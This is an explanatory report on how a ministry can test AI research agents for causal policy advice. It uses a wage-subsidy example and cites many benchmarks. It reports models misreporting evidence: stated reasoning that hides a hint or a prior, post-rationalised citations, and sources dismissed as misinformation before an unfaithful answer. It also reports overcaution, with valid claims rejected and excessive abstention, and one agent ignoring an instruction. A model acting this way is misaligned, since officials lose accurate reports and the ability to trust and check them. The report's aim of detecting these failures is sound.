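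A bigger problem is that the study's scoring rewards discussion of causal relationships, which the academic prompt and the request to reconsider both mention but the advisory prompt doesn't. The gap may therefore reflect what the models were told to discuss as much as the pressure to give advice. A fairer test would ask for advice and mention causal relationships in the same prompt.

The measurements also depend on scoring that Okumura designed and one model, Opus 4.7, carried out. Opus 4.7 was also one of the models tested. Only Okumura checked the scoring, using 50 of Opus 4.7's advisory answers, and agreed with the model on 90% of them. All the prompts were in Japanese, and they covered only six scenarios, each repeated ten times, which is weak evidence of how models would handle health or employment policy. Answers were also generally limited to 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part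 of a word), which may have cut off caveats at the end of a long plan.

Even so, the remedy takes very little effort. A ministry can ask "How should we judge this evidence?" before it asks for a recommendation, and ask for a causal review afterwards. Okumura suggests giving the review to a separate agent that had no part in the proposal, but didn't test this.

### When an adviser can leave out a caveat

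Some answers that rated poorly under Okumura's scoring may have been good advice. A model's recommendation to try AI in one department for three months before deciding would be sensible, but it would probably score no more than 1 without a specific alternative explanation or a control group. Advisers often leave out doubts that wouldn't affect the decision, and a minister with ten minutes may prefer a memo without them.

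A reasonable test of whether a caveat matters is whether knowing it might change the reader's decision. The lack of a comparison group in studies D, E and F clearly could, because leaving those studies out lowers the pooled gain from 7.2 points to 1.5. An agent that recommends spending £60 million on the subsidy has to mention this. The caveat matters much less for a £3 million pilot that gives 1,000 young people the subsidy by lottery, since the pilot would have its own comparison group. In either case, the lack of a written analysis plan for Trial B could go in a footnote.

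Too much caution also does harm. All of Okumura's scenarios had weak evidence, so a model that doubted everything would have scored 100%. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (Chang, 2026) used 454 short cases that included valid claims. Claude 3.5 Haiku rejected 60% of the valid claims about associations. On questions about what would have happened otherwise, GPT-5.2 said 92% of the time that the answer depended on missing information, and it was worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo at rejecting invalid claims.

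For this reason, Chang scores three skills separately: accepting valid claims, rejecting invalid ones, and abstaining when a case can't be settled. A ministry could run a similar test by giving the agent a well-run trial with a large, clear effect. If the agent adds the same warnings to that trial as to study E, its warnings aren't much use.

### What can change an effect in a new setting

Even if everyone accepts the results of the trials, the ministry still has to decide whether the subsidy would have the same effect in its own country. *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (2026) distinguishes between generalising a result to the population a study sampled and transporting it to a different population. Using a foreign trial requires transporting its result, which this report calls transfer.

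A difference between two places matters only if it changes the effect. For the wage subsidy, the likely candidates are:

| Feature | How it could change the effect |
|---|---|
| People | People who have been out of work for a long time may gain more than those who were about to find a job |
| Delivery | Employers may ignore a subsidy that takes hours of paperwork to claim |
| Existing help | The subsidy adds less if jobseekers already get good coaching |
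| Job market | A recession leaves few vacancies to subsidise, while in a boom most people would find work anyway |
| Scale | A scheme for 20,000 people may take more jobs from other workers than a trial for 500 |
| Employers' beliefs | If employers see the subsidy as a sign of a weak applicant, it could reduce hiring |

Most of these would make the gain larger or smaller, but the last could turn it into a loss.

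If the difference is in who takes part, researchers can adjust for it by giving each group its share in the new population. Suppose that Trial B's subsidy added 6 points among people who had been out of work for over a year, who made up 40% of its participants, and 1 point among everyone else:

average effect in Trial B = 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 1 = 3 points

If only 10% of the ministry's jobseekers have been out of work that long, the expected effect falls to 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.5 points. If the ministry offered the subsidy mainly to this group, so that they made up 80% of participants, the expected effect would reach the 5-point threshold. Targeting the subsidy this way is a promising idea for a new trial but weak grounds for a national scheme, because the 6-point estimate comes from only 40% of a small trial and its 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.2 to 12.2.

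The adjustment also requires a strong assumption, which *Combining BART and Principal Stratification to estimate the effect of intermediate variables* (2024) sets out in a study of family planning and employment in Nigeria. Among people with the same recorded characteristics, either the participants must be like a random sample of the population, or the effect must not depend on anything unrecorded. If Trial B attracted unusually motivated people and nobody recorded motivation, reweighting by time out of work wouldn't correct for that difference.

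It also can't help if the same kind of person responds differently in the new place. During a recession, the gains of 6 and 1 points might both fall to nearly zero. *Subgroup Identification and Individualized Treatment Policies* (2026), a tutorial on medical trials, calls such a change harder to deal with than a difference in who takes part.

An agent that claims an effect will hold elsewhere should therefore describe where and when each study took place, identify the features most likely to change the effect, and compare the study settings with the new one on those features. It should also give evidence that those features matter, such as results that differ between groups, and adjust its estimate or certainty accordingly. The agent's report did none of this.

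A ministry without the data to make such adjustments can work backwards from the decision. The pooled gain in the trials was 1.5 points, so the subsidy would have to work more than three times as well here to reach 5 points. If nobody can suggest why it would, the case for extending the scheme is weak. *Sharp Bounds for Treatment Effect Generalization under Outcome Distribution Shift* (2026) formalizes this idea by calculating the range of possible effects in the new population for a given amount of unexplained difference.

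### How models carry findings between settings

*EconCausal* directly tests whether models can judge if a causal finding from one setting holds in another. For the latest version, from October 2026, Lee and colleagues collected 10,490 findings from 2,595 economics and finance papers. One model extracted the findings, and three others checked them. Economists then reviewed a sample of the findings that passed and approved 87% of it. Each finding records a setting, a policy or other cause, an outcome and one of four results: an increase, a decrease, no significant effect, or a mixture.

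The benchmark has three tasks:

| Task | What the model receives | Questions | Average accuracy of 19 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict a result | The setting, cause and outcome of one study | 1,807 | 69% in economics, 67% in finance |
| Predict across settings | The same, plus the result of a related study from another setting | 415 | 74.75% |
| Predict with a corrupted source | The same, but with a false result for the related study | 1,245 | 58.66% |

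In one example of the cross-setting task, a higher subsidy increased insurance take-up in a field experiment in Jiangxi, China. The model has to predict how a higher subsidy would affect take-up in a different insurance scheme.

The models averaged 74.75%, only 4.63 percentage points more than a model would score by always copying the related study's result. That strategy would score 70.12% because the two studies agree in that share of pairs. The models averaged only 44.27% on the harder cases, the 124 pairs in which the results differ.

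To find out what the related study contributed, Lee and colleagues also ran the test without it, and again with an unrelated study in its place. The average accuracies were:

| | No other study | Unrelated study | Related study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results agree (291 pairs) | 83.3% | 79.4% | 87.7% |
| Results differ (124 pairs) | 55.8% | 51.8% | 44.3% |
| All 415 pairs | 75.1% | 71.2% | 74.7% |

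Some of this pattern is unavoidable, because anyone who learns from a related study will do better when the results agree and worse when they don't. But someone who could tell when a finding transfers should do better overall. The models' overall accuracy barely changed, because the related study helped them on some questions and misled them on others.

Some of the 124 disagreements may not reflect real differences between settings. If a policy adds 2 points everywhere and every study has a standard error of 1, about half the studies will find a significant increase, so two such studies will fall into different categories about half the time. Chance can't be the whole explanation, because the related study lowered accuracy even more, by 17 points, in the 50 pairs where one study found an increase and the other a decrease.

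In the corrupted-source task, the model sees a false result in place of the related study's real one, without warning. In nearly half of cases, the model's prediction changed depending on which false result it saw. This shows how an error in an agent's notes on one study could spread to its conclusions about another setting, though it would be unfair to count it against the models, which had no reason to doubt the source.

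Three economists tried ten questions from each task. On the cross-setting questions, they scored 70.0%, and the commercial models averaged 68.9%. The economists did better where the results differed (47.2% against 36.3%) but much worse with corrupted sources (23.3% against 50.3%). Three people are too few to show whether experts or models do better, but their scores suggest that the task is hard for experts too.

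The averages also include small and old models. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.6% on the cross-setting task and 80.6% on the pairs that differed. It may have memorized some of the papers, since it could name the title, journal and an author for 78% of a sample of them when given only their descriptions. However, Lee and colleagues found no consistent link between naming a paper and predicting its result. Gemini still scored 82.2% on a separate set of pairs whose target papers came out after August 2025.

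The models recognised only 19.16% of null results. This is partly excusable because null results are uncommon in the collection, so guessing that a policy had some effect is usually right. But guessing this way is a bad habit for a ministry's adviser, whose job includes warning that a policy may do nothing.

Describing the target setting raised average accuracy on the cross-setting questions by almost 6 points, but expanding the descriptions from 100 words to 300 added less than 1 point. A ministry should therefore describe its own setting to the agent, focusing on the few features that could change the effect.

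### Why predicting a result is not identifying a cause

Lee and colleagues describe their benchmark as a test of prediction "rather than causal identification". The correct answer is the finding the study reported. A model can reach it through economic intuition or memory, without knowing what the study compared. If study E were in the collection, a model that predicted an increase would be marked correct, even if the economic recovery had caused the whole gain. The four categories also leave out the size of the effect.

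*CausalVerify* (Zhang, Parra and colleagues, 2026) tested models' analyses by giving them datasets and checking the estimates their code produced. Of the 426 analyses that ran without an error message, 15.5% did not produce a correct estimate, even though any estimate within 50% of the reference value counted as correct. By a simple keyword check, the models' text stated the true direction of the effect in 67.8% of correct analyses and 60.0% of incorrect ones. Stating the right direction was therefore very weak evidence that the analysis was correct.

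Agreement between models isn't a much better check. In one early regression discontinuity task, all nine models produced code that ran, and models from two companies both estimated 5.075, when the reference estimate was 1.428.

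## Testing whether the conclusion came from the studies or from the model's prior

Suppose the ministry sends its corrections to the agent and gets back a better report, which concludes that "a wage subsidy probably slightly raises youth employment", cites the three trials and gives their pooled gain of 1.5 points. This report would pass every check so far, but its conclusion could still come from the model's prior. The model might have predicted a small gain before it opened any study, written the conclusion on that basis and added the trials afterwards.

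A model that doesn't use its studies will be wrong whenever their findings contradict its prior. The ministry may not mind in this case, because the conclusion is right, but it will ask the agent other questions.

A model can produce the same text whether it drew its conclusion from the studies or from its prior, so closer reading won't show which it did. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) makes the same point about medicine, where a model can be complete and correct even though its stated reasoning did not cause its answer. To find out, the judge has to alter the studies and run the agent again.

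### Correct citations and relied-on citations

A citation is correct if the document supports the statement. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation faithful only if the document also helped to cause the statement. In the paper's example, a model names Berlin as the capital of Germany and cites a page that confirms it. The citation is correct whether the model took the answer from the page or already knew it and then looked for a page that agreed. The paper calls the second case post-rationalisation.

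Researchers tested for post-rationalisation by asking Command R+, a 2024 model built to answer with citations, to answer questions from five passages. They then copied a few words of its answer into a passage it had not cited for those words, and asked again. When the model repeated its original statement, it cited the altered passage 12% to 57% of the time, depending on the kind of passage.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. When Khan and Bhuyan added four words of that answer to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary, although the article about Ledger was still available.

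Citations followed the planted words for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of Wikipedia questions, and for 3% on a set based on other web pages. Three search agents trained from the same model, mainly by rewarding correct answers, did no better.

Khan and Bhuyan also ran the test without planting any words, a control that the original study lacked. The control mattered most when they planted words in a passage that the model already cited for a different sentence. Because they had chosen passages the model already cited, it cited them 100% of the time before they planted anything. Afterward, it cited them somewhere in its answer 79% to 90% of the time. Without the control, that second figure could be mistaken for evidence that the planted words led the model to cite the passage. Any test that alters the studies needs a similar comparison with unaltered ones.

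A citation can also move for a legitimate reason. After the planting, the cartoon summary does contain the words of the claim, and the prompt limited the model to answering from the passages. Khan and Bhuyan did not check how often this explains the result. Their rates come from a small model, so they are weak evidence of how often a current research agent does this, but they are a good reason not to treat a citation as a record of where an answer came from.

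### What the stated reasoning leaves out

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a judge might look there for signs of the prior. Researchers usually test whether this works by adding a hint to a question. If the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether the reasoning mentions it. In a well-known early test by Anthropic, which makes Claude, the reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

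Those figures come from *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), which reports the same kind of test on 12 open-weight models with 498 multiple-choice questions. The models acknowledged the hint's influence between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time. When the hint was an answer the user suggested, the average was 53.9%. These rates are approximate because three ways of classifying the same responses gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

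In a keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts contained acknowledgements, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. The ministry normally sees only the final answer, and several recent commercial models show users only a summary of their reasoning. A prior may be even harder for a model to report than a hint, because it isn't written in the prompt.

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes a test closer to a research agent's work. A forecasting model read news articles and estimated the probability of an event, and the researchers removed one article at a time. Removing an article moved the forecast by more than 5 percentage points in 460 cases, and in 107 of those (23%) the model's stated reasoning didn't change.

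Models can also explain away a source. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined the reasoning of three models that had to handle opposing sources faithfully. DeepSeek-V3 did so in 81% of cases. GPT-4o's most common failure was to override a source without mentioning it. In 65% of Claude Sonnet's reasoning texts, and 97% of those on safety and social topics, the model argued that the source was misinformation and then gave an unfaithful answer. Without seeing the original instructions, a reader might think this reasoning was responsible. Policy research covers many social topics, so a ministry can't assume that its agent will report an unwelcome study accurately.

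### Why a prior is not a fault

An economist who has read fifty evaluations of wage subsidies should not forget them when the fifty-first arrives. Bayes' rule gives the sensible way to combine old knowledge with new evidence:

odds after reading = odds before reading × strength of the new evidence

Suppose a model has good grounds for odds of 9 to 1 that a policy works, which is a probability of 90%. The supplied studies favour "it does not work" by 3 to 1, meaning that such results would be three times as likely if the policy did not work. Then:

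odds that the policy works = 9 × 1/3 = 3, or 3 to 1

Although the probability has fallen from 90% to 75%, it is still reasonable to believe that the policy works. But writing that "the evidence shows the policy works" would be false, because the supplied studies are evidence against it. An accurate report would state that the supplied studies suggest the policy doesn't work, but that earlier research still makes it likely that it does. It should also name the earlier research, since a prior based on fifty evaluations deserves more weight than one based on opinion columns.

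Readers need the model's prior and the evidence from the studies reported separately because they have priors of their own. An official who starts at even odds and learns what the studies found should end at 3 to 1 against the policy working. If the report gives only the conclusion that the policy probably works, the official may take this as new evidence and become more confident in the policy instead of less. An official who already knows the earlier research might count it twice.

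Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, use the same reasoning to show why a model can't rely on a fixed rule such as "always trust the documents", because the best choice depends on how often the documents are right. They tested several methods on the same questions with correct and corrupted background facts, and scored each method by its percentage of correct answers minus its percentage of wrong ones. On one model, Qwen3.5, methods that followed the supplied facts or left the choice to the model scored 64 to 72 when the facts were correct and −57 to −74 when they were wrong. Two methods that started from the model's memory avoided such low scores when the facts were wrong, but scored only 40 and 1 when they were correct.

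The size of a disagreement between a model and a document also doesn't show which one is wrong, because it can be just as large in either case. Pham Van and Tran's system therefore outputs both answers, then chooses between them using an estimate of how often the documents are right. A ministry can take the first step by asking the agent what the studies found and, separately, what it would have expected without them. Risk-of-bias ratings are a good basis for deciding how far to trust the studies.

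### Which way models lean on economic policy

A judge who knows which conclusions a model is likely to favour can design a better test. The most direct evidence on economic policy comes from Lee and colleagues' study of ideological bias. In it, 17 of 20 models predicted published results better when those results matched what supporters of government intervention would expect. To find contested results, the researchers gave four models the setting, policy and outcome variable of each *EconCausal* finding, but not the result, and asked what supporters of intervention and supporters of free markets would each expect. For example, free-market supporters would expect a minimum wage increase to reduce hiring, while supporters of intervention would expect employment not to fall.

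The two expectations differed for 1,056 findings, about a tenth of the total. The published result matched the pro-intervention expectation in 507 of these and the free-market expectation in 371. In the rest it matched neither. The 20 models then predicted the published results, with these accuracies:

| Accuracy on | 13 commercial models | 7 open models |
|---|---|---|
| Findings where both sides expect the same | 74.5% | 63.8% |
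| All 1,056 contested findings | 60.8% | 51.7% |
| Results that matched the pro-intervention expectation | 72.5% | 66.1% |
| Results that matched the free-market expectation | 64.1% | 51.9% |
| Gap between the last two, before rounding | 8.5 points | 14.2 points |

The three exceptions to the pro-intervention lean were Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, which did better on the free-market results by 3.3, 0.9 and 0.4 points. The last two differences are so small that it is more accurate to call those models balanced. Claude Haiku 4.5 leaned towards intervention by 12.8 points, so a ministry can't judge a model's lean by its maker. The most recent models tended to lean less.

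Differences in difficulty explain little of the gap, which barely narrowed when Lee and colleagues matched 352 findings on each side by topic and by GPT-5-mini's difficulty ratings. The gap also persisted across several rewordings of the prompt, and adding a worked example did not reliably remove it.

Some of the lean seems to predate the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Two Qwen models had gaps of 9.9 and 11.5 points before that training, and 20.3 and 16.4 points after it.

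Models labelled the ideologies, which is a weakness of the study. Two economics professors accepted 94% and 98% of the labels in a sample of 126. But they saw each label before judging it, and it is easier to agree with a plausible label than to arrive at the same one independently.

A reasonable prior could also produce part of the gap. Of the 878 results that matched one side, 57.7% matched the pro-intervention expectation, and nearly the same share (59.5%) of the models' predictions that matched one side did too. Someone who guessed "pro-intervention" 59.5% of the time, knowing nothing about the individual findings, would be right on 59.5% of the pro-intervention results and 40.5% of the others, a gap of 19 points. Matching the findings by difficulty wouldn't remove this effect. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the mix of published results may contribute to the gap, and that the published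 literature may be skewed.

More importantly for a ministry, the models saw a description of each setting but no studies, so the test measures what they expect and can't show whether they would change their minds after reading contrary evidence. Most models lean towards expecting government programmes to work, which suggests looking for errors in that direction. The most useful test of the wage-subsidy agent is therefore one where the studies find that the subsidy fails.

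### When documents contradict the model

Two benchmarks from 2024 shaped research on this question. ClashEval gave models documents with altered facts and compared their answers with the ones they gave without the documents. ConflictingQA paired contested questions with real web pages that supported opposite answers. Both benchmarks tested models that are now out of date, but Pham Van and Tran still use ClashEval to test new methods.

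*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* tested five newer models on 450 simple factual questions, such as who directed a film. When the prompt included a sentence with a false answer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 adopted it 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the models gave their own answer first and then saw the same sentence as a new source, these rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%. The models adopted the false answer less often when the fact was about something well known. When the prompt told them to use their own knowledge, the rate ranged from 6% to 71% across models.

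The judge should ask for the model's prior in a separate session, because a model that has just committed to an answer treats the documents differently. Asking after the model has seen the documents doesn't work either. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) acknowledges that an answer a model gives "from memory" with the documents in view is not a document-free prior. The judge should also word the request the same way in every run.

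Models also readily accept strange research findings. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) replaced the treatment in questions and trial reports from the MedEvidence benchmark with a made-up word, an unrelated medical treatment, an everyday object or a toxic substance. The nine models they tested often answered that the effect was uncertain when they weren't given the trial reports, but mostly accepted the findings when they were, even for heroin or a bowling ball. One response suggested that a "SIM card" might be a flat, absorbable material. Even when the prompt encouraged scepticism, replacing the real treatment raised each model's rate of "uncertain" answers by less than 13 percentage points on average.

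The evidence in these tests was simpler than the ministry's, so the results may not mean that prior-driven conclusions are rare in current models. The film questions each came with a single unambiguous sentence, and most of the medical questions relied on one to three trials. The ministry's six studies have conflicting findings. A model can cite all six accurately, but its prior can still influence which ones it emphasises. The prior can also influence the search for studies, which none of these tests included.

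### Six tests of an agent

For all these tests, the judge should save the studies as files and turn off web search, since the agent could otherwise look up the originals. The judge should also run each version, including the unaltered one, several times, using a new session for each run.

| Test | What the judge does | Sign of a prior-driven conclusion | Other possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
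| Ask without documents | Asks the same question with no studies attached | The answer matches the report in direction and confidence | The studies happen to agree with the prior |
| Remove the key studies | Takes out the studies that the conclusion depends on | The conclusion is just as strong | The remaining studies support it too |
| Reverse the findings | Rewrites gains as losses throughout | The report still finds a gain | The editing left clues to the original result |
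| Hide names | Replaces the names of authors, journals and the policy with neutral labels | The conclusion changes | The policy's name told the model something useful |
| Shuffle the order | Supplies the same studies in a different order | None, because this test measures instability | Ordinary variation between runs |
| Use new studies | Picks surprising studies published after the model's training | The report gives the expected result instead of the published one | The model misread an unfamiliar study |

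The first test only shows what the model's prior is. If nine of ten runs without documents predict a small gain, the corrected wage-subsidy report could have come from either the prior or the trials.

Removing one study may not show whether the conclusion came from the studies. Without Trial C, the trials' pooled gain falls only from 1.5 points to 1.4, so the conclusion should stay the same. If the judge removes all three trials, no remaining study meets the ministry's rule about comparison groups, and the agent should report that there is no usable evidence. An agent that still writes "probably slightly raises" can evidently reach that conclusion without the trials.

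A reversal has to be consistent across the title, abstract, tables and discussion. Tayebi Arasteh used short claims, which are easier to reverse. If a trial found that vitamin A increased iron in the blood, the reversed claim was that vitamin A decreased it. A null result has no clear opposite. The wage-subsidy trials are also hard to reverse, because changing a gain of 1.5 points to a loss of 1.5 points replaces one small effect with another.

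For the wage subsidy, it would be more revealing to swap the results of the two kinds of study. The trials get the large gains (9, 11 and 10 points), the before-and-after studies get the small ones (1, 3 and 2), and the standard errors stay where they were. The agent sees the same six estimates, but the right conclusion is very different:

| How the agent reaches its conclusion | Original studies | After the swap |
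|---|---|---|
| It relies on the trials | 1.5 points | 9.5 points |
| It pools all six studies by precision | 7.2 points | 4.5 points |
| It follows its prior | Whatever it expected | The same |

After the swap, an agent that wrote "substantially" because it relied on weak studies should weaken its conclusion, while one that followed its prior should keep the same conclusion. A good agent should change its answer from "slightly" to "substantially".

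Hiding the names of authors and journals does little harm, because a study's fame shouldn't affect what it found. Hiding the policy is more debatable, because a reader who knows only that "Programme K" raised employment can't consider whether employers would have hired the same people anyway. A model may also recognise a famous study from its details, even without the names.

Shuffling the studies shows how large a change in the conclusions has to be to count as evidence that the model used them. If reordering the studies changes one conclusion in ten, and reversing their findings also changes one in ten, the reversal gives no evidence that the model used them. Using new studies rules out memory of the published result, but the model can still expect such policies to work in general.

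The judge can make scoring easier by asking the agent to end each report with "raises", "lowers" or "no clear effect". Leaving another model to score full reports is risky. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) points out that a model used as a grader has to reconcile its own prior with the reference answer. If its prior is also that subsidies work, it might mark a correct reading of reversed studies as wrong.

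### A trial of 40 questions

One question can't show how an agent usually behaves, so the ministry might run a larger test. In this invented example, it picks 40 policy questions on which the model, asked without documents, consistently expects a particular direction of effect. Each question has an original set of studies and a reversed set. One of the two agrees with the model's prior and the other contradicts it. The agent answers from each set separately, which makes 80 runs:

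| Set of studies | Agent's conclusion followed the studies |
|---|---|
| Agrees with the prior | 38 of 40 (95%) |
| Contradicts the prior | 22 of 40 (55%) |

The agent failed to follow the studies in 5% of the sets that agreed with its prior and 45% of the sets that contradicted it, a gap of 40 percentage points. An agent that used only the studies would have a gap of about zero. One that always repeated its prior would have a gap of 100 points, because it would follow every set that agreed with the prior and none that contradicted it. The two failures on sets that agreed are probably ordinary mistakes, such as misreading a table, so the 40-point gap is the increase in the failure rate due to the conflict with the prior.

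The results for each pair are more informative:

| Result for the pair | Questions |
|---|---|
| Followed both sets | 21 |
| Followed only the set that agreed with the prior | 17 |
| Followed only the set that contradicted the prior | 1 |
| Followed neither | 1 |

For 21 of the 40 questions, the agent's conclusion changed when the studies changed, as it should if it was based on them. For 17, the agent kept to its prior whatever the studies found. With so few questions, the 95% confidence interval for the gap is wide, from about 23 to 57 points, but it is far enough from zero to show that the agent treats evidence against its prior differently from evidence that supports it.

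An ordinary accuracy test, which uses only the original studies, could miss most of this. Suppose the model's prior matched the original studies on 30 of the 40 questions, and the agent followed the studies on 29 of those 30 and on 5 of the other 10. It would score 34 out of 40, or 85%, but that score would not show that the agent was right only half the time when the studies differed from the model's prior.

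### Are reversed studies a fair test?

A careful reader might notice that a reversed study has been edited. For example, its tables may now show job losses while a paragraph still explains why employers welcomed the scheme. An agent could reasonably distrust such a paper, but this would make it look less responsive to evidence than it is. The older experiments on conflicting documents also suggest that models are more likely to reject badly edited text than fluent text.

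The 40 questions can already help show whether clumsy editing caused the agent's failures, because 10 of the sets that contradicted the prior were unedited originals. The agent followed 5 of those 10 (50%) and 17 of the 30 reversed sets that contradicted the prior (57%). It did no better with the unedited studies, so clumsy editing is unlikely to explain its failures, although 10 sets is a small number. If it had followed all 10 originals and only 12 of the 30 reversed sets, editing would be the most likely explanation. The ministry could also reword some studies without changing their findings, to see whether editing alone affects the answers.

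A more serious objection is that a good reader should discount implausible findings. If fifty evaluations found that a policy works and the supplied studies find that it does harm, a reader who immediately concludes that it is harmful is gullible. The Bayesian example supports this objection, since the model was right to still conclude that the policy worked.

But discounting a study changes what a reader should believe about the policy, not what the study found. The judge can therefore ask two questions in each run: what do these studies find, and what is most likely to be true, considering everything? The gap should be close to zero on the first question, however strong the prior is. Some gap is reasonable on the second, provided the agent explains why it discounted the studies and changes its conclusion when the evidence against it is strong enough. A model with prior odds of 9 to 1 can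 keep its conclusion against evidence of 3 to 1, but evidence of 30 to 1 should leave it with odds of about 3 to 1 the other way.

A model that ignored a study may not have been exercising good judgement. The models that Mo and colleagues tested accepted trial results for bowling balls, so they did not reliably reject implausible findings. If the wage-subsidy agent reports that "the studies show gains" when they show losses, it has misreported them, even if there were good reasons to expect gains.

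Those models also show why a gap of zero isn't enough to pass. An agent that accepts whatever it reads would have no gap, but it would rely on the before-and-after studies as readily as on the trials. The ministry should therefore also run the swap, and trust the agent only if it follows the trials both times.

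## Building an evaluation of an AI research assistant

The checks so far assess a single report. A ministry that wants to use the same agent every week also needs to know how often the agent is wrong and which mistakes it tends to make. The ministry can find out by giving the agent questions that careful reviewers have already answered and comparing the two sets of answers.

### Choosing the questions

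On a test where 80 of 100 policies work, an agent that always answers "it works" scores 80%. A fair test needs several kinds of right answer in roughly equal numbers. These examples are invented:

| Right answer | Example | Mistake it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| A clear gain | Several good trials find that coaching shortens unemployment | Doubting everything |
| A clear loss | Good trials find that a training course delays people's return to work | Assuming that programmes help |
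| No effect large enough to matter | The wage-subsidy trials, with a gain of at most about 3 points | Turning a small effect into a large one |
| A mixed effect | A subsidy helps people who have been out of work for a year but nobody else | Forcing a single answer |
| Too little evidence | Only before-and-after studies exist | Accepting weak designs |

The agent that always answers "it works" would now score 20%. Null results should get a full share because the models tested on *EconCausal* recognised so few of them. The problem may start during data extraction, before a model draws any conclusion. *Will generative AI help solve systematic literature reviews?*, a two-year evaluation based on completed medical reviews, found that AI systems extracted data less completely from studies with non-significant findings.

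Some questions should be politically contested, with results that go against each side equally often. Most models predict results better when government intervention succeeds, so a test made up of successful programmes would overstate their accuracy.

The source documents should vary too. Nesta built Policy Atlas's data extraction for single studies, and the extraction ran into problems with systematic reviews, which report combined findings.

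The ministry learns less from ten questions about wage subsidies in ten countries than from ten questions about different policies, because an agent that misunderstands wage subsidies may fail all ten questions about them. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) makes the same point about safety tests, which often use many prompts generated from a few templates.

### Agreeing on the right answers

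Two reviewers should independently work out each answer before anyone runs the agent. They should record the direction of the effect, its size and confidence interval, the certainty of the evidence, and the studies the answer depends on.

The reviewers will sometimes disagree. In *Knowledge Synthesis Review Framework* (Shafqat, Patterson and Liss, 2026), two experts independently decided which of 244 documents were relevant to a review, and disagreed on about 19. Reviewers probably disagree more about causal conclusions than about relevance.

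When two reviewers disagree because one missed a study or misread a table, they can correct the mistake. If the disagreement is a matter of judgement, forcing a consensus would hide real doubt, so it is better to accept both answers. Suppose one reviewer rates the certainty of the evidence from the wage-subsidy trials as moderate and the other rates it as low. The agent should get full marks for writing that the subsidy "probably slightly raises" or "may slightly raise" employment, and no marks for writing that it "substantially raises" employment. If the reviewers can't agree on the direction of the effect, the agent should pass only if it describes the disagreement.

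The reviewers can also both be wrong, for instance if they missed a trial that the agent found. When the agent's answer differs from theirs, a third person should compare the two without knowing which is the agent's. Rechecking only the disagreements can raise the agent's score but never lower it, so the third person should also recheck a sample of the questions on which the agent and the reviewers agreed.

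### Keeping the published answer out of reach

Data leakage here means the agent can get the answer without doing the work. It might find the published review online during the test, or the model might have read it during training.

*DeepResearch Bench II* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) turns expert-written articles into 132 research tasks with marking criteria. The rules on its project page bar agents from relying on the original article. A report scores 1 or 0 on each criterion, or −1 if its evidence for the point comes from that article.

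This penalty applies only to agents that cite the review. An agent could read it, look up the studies it lists and cite those instead. The ministry should block the review in the software, along with any press releases and summaries of it, and read the search log afterwards. Instructing the agent to avoid them isn't enough, because NotebookLM ignored an instruction in the test on weather articles.

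Blocking access to the review makes the test less realistic, because a good agent should use a good review when one exists. The blocked runs show how the agent would handle a question that nobody has reviewed, and a few runs with the review available will show how it performs in ordinary use.

The ministry can rule out memory of the answer by choosing reviews published after the model's training ended, or by paying for an update that nobody has published yet. Shafqat and colleagues tested three models for memory effects and found that they did no worse on 27 news articles published after their training than on older ones. But the newer articles had simpler layouts, and the models only had to copy out details such as titles, authors and dates, so the result is weak evidence about whether memory affects a model's conclusions.

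The people running the test can also cause leakage. If they adjust the prompt until the agent does well on the test questions, its score will overstate how well it does on new ones. They should adjust the prompt using a separate set of questions.

### Repeating the runs and blinding the graders

*Can AI produce reliable and consistent data analysis?* (Kappe and Dzebo, 2025) reports that the Stockholm Environment Institute ran its document-reading tool about ten times on each of four policy documents. Consistency between runs ranged from 69% to 90%. Often three or four runs gave similar results and another differed for no clear reason. A ministry that ran each question only once could get the result that differs, so it should run each question several times and report the range as well as the average.

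Graders shouldn't know which tool wrote a report. Shafqat and colleagues removed the systems' names and shuffled their outputs, a sensible precaution because one of the two graders was also an author of the study. Layout can also reveal the tool, so converting everything to plain text helps. Including reports by human analysts on the same questions lets the ministry compare the tools fairly with what it would otherwise have used.

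### Scoring each stage and weighing the harm

An agent can reach the right conclusion because two mistakes cancel out. Scoring the search, the citations, the risk-of-bias ratings, the weighting and the causal inference separately shows which steps need fixing. It also helps explain why an agent that seems good at every step can still produce many faulty reports. If it gets each of the five steps right 90% of the time, and its mistakes are unrelated, it gets all five right in only 59% of reports.

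The ministry can find out where errors begin by testing each stage with the correct output of the previous one as input. If the agent still weighs studies badly when given the right studies and ratings, a better search tool won't fix the problem.

Errors also differ in the harm they do. The ministry values each extra young person in work at £60,000, and the full scheme would spend £60 million on 20,000 subsidies. The two main mistakes would cost:

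| Mistake | Extra young people in work if the ministry pays | Value to the ministry | Loss from the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reports 7.2 points, but the true gain is 1.5 | 300 | £18 million | £42 million wasted |
| The agent reports 1.5 points, but the true gain is 7.2 | 1,440 | £86.4 million | £26.4 million of benefit missed |

On these figures, the false promise does about 1.6 times as much harm as the false warning, and a misspelt author's name does almost none. The ministry should separately count the errors that would change its decision, because an average can hide them.

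### Retesting after a change

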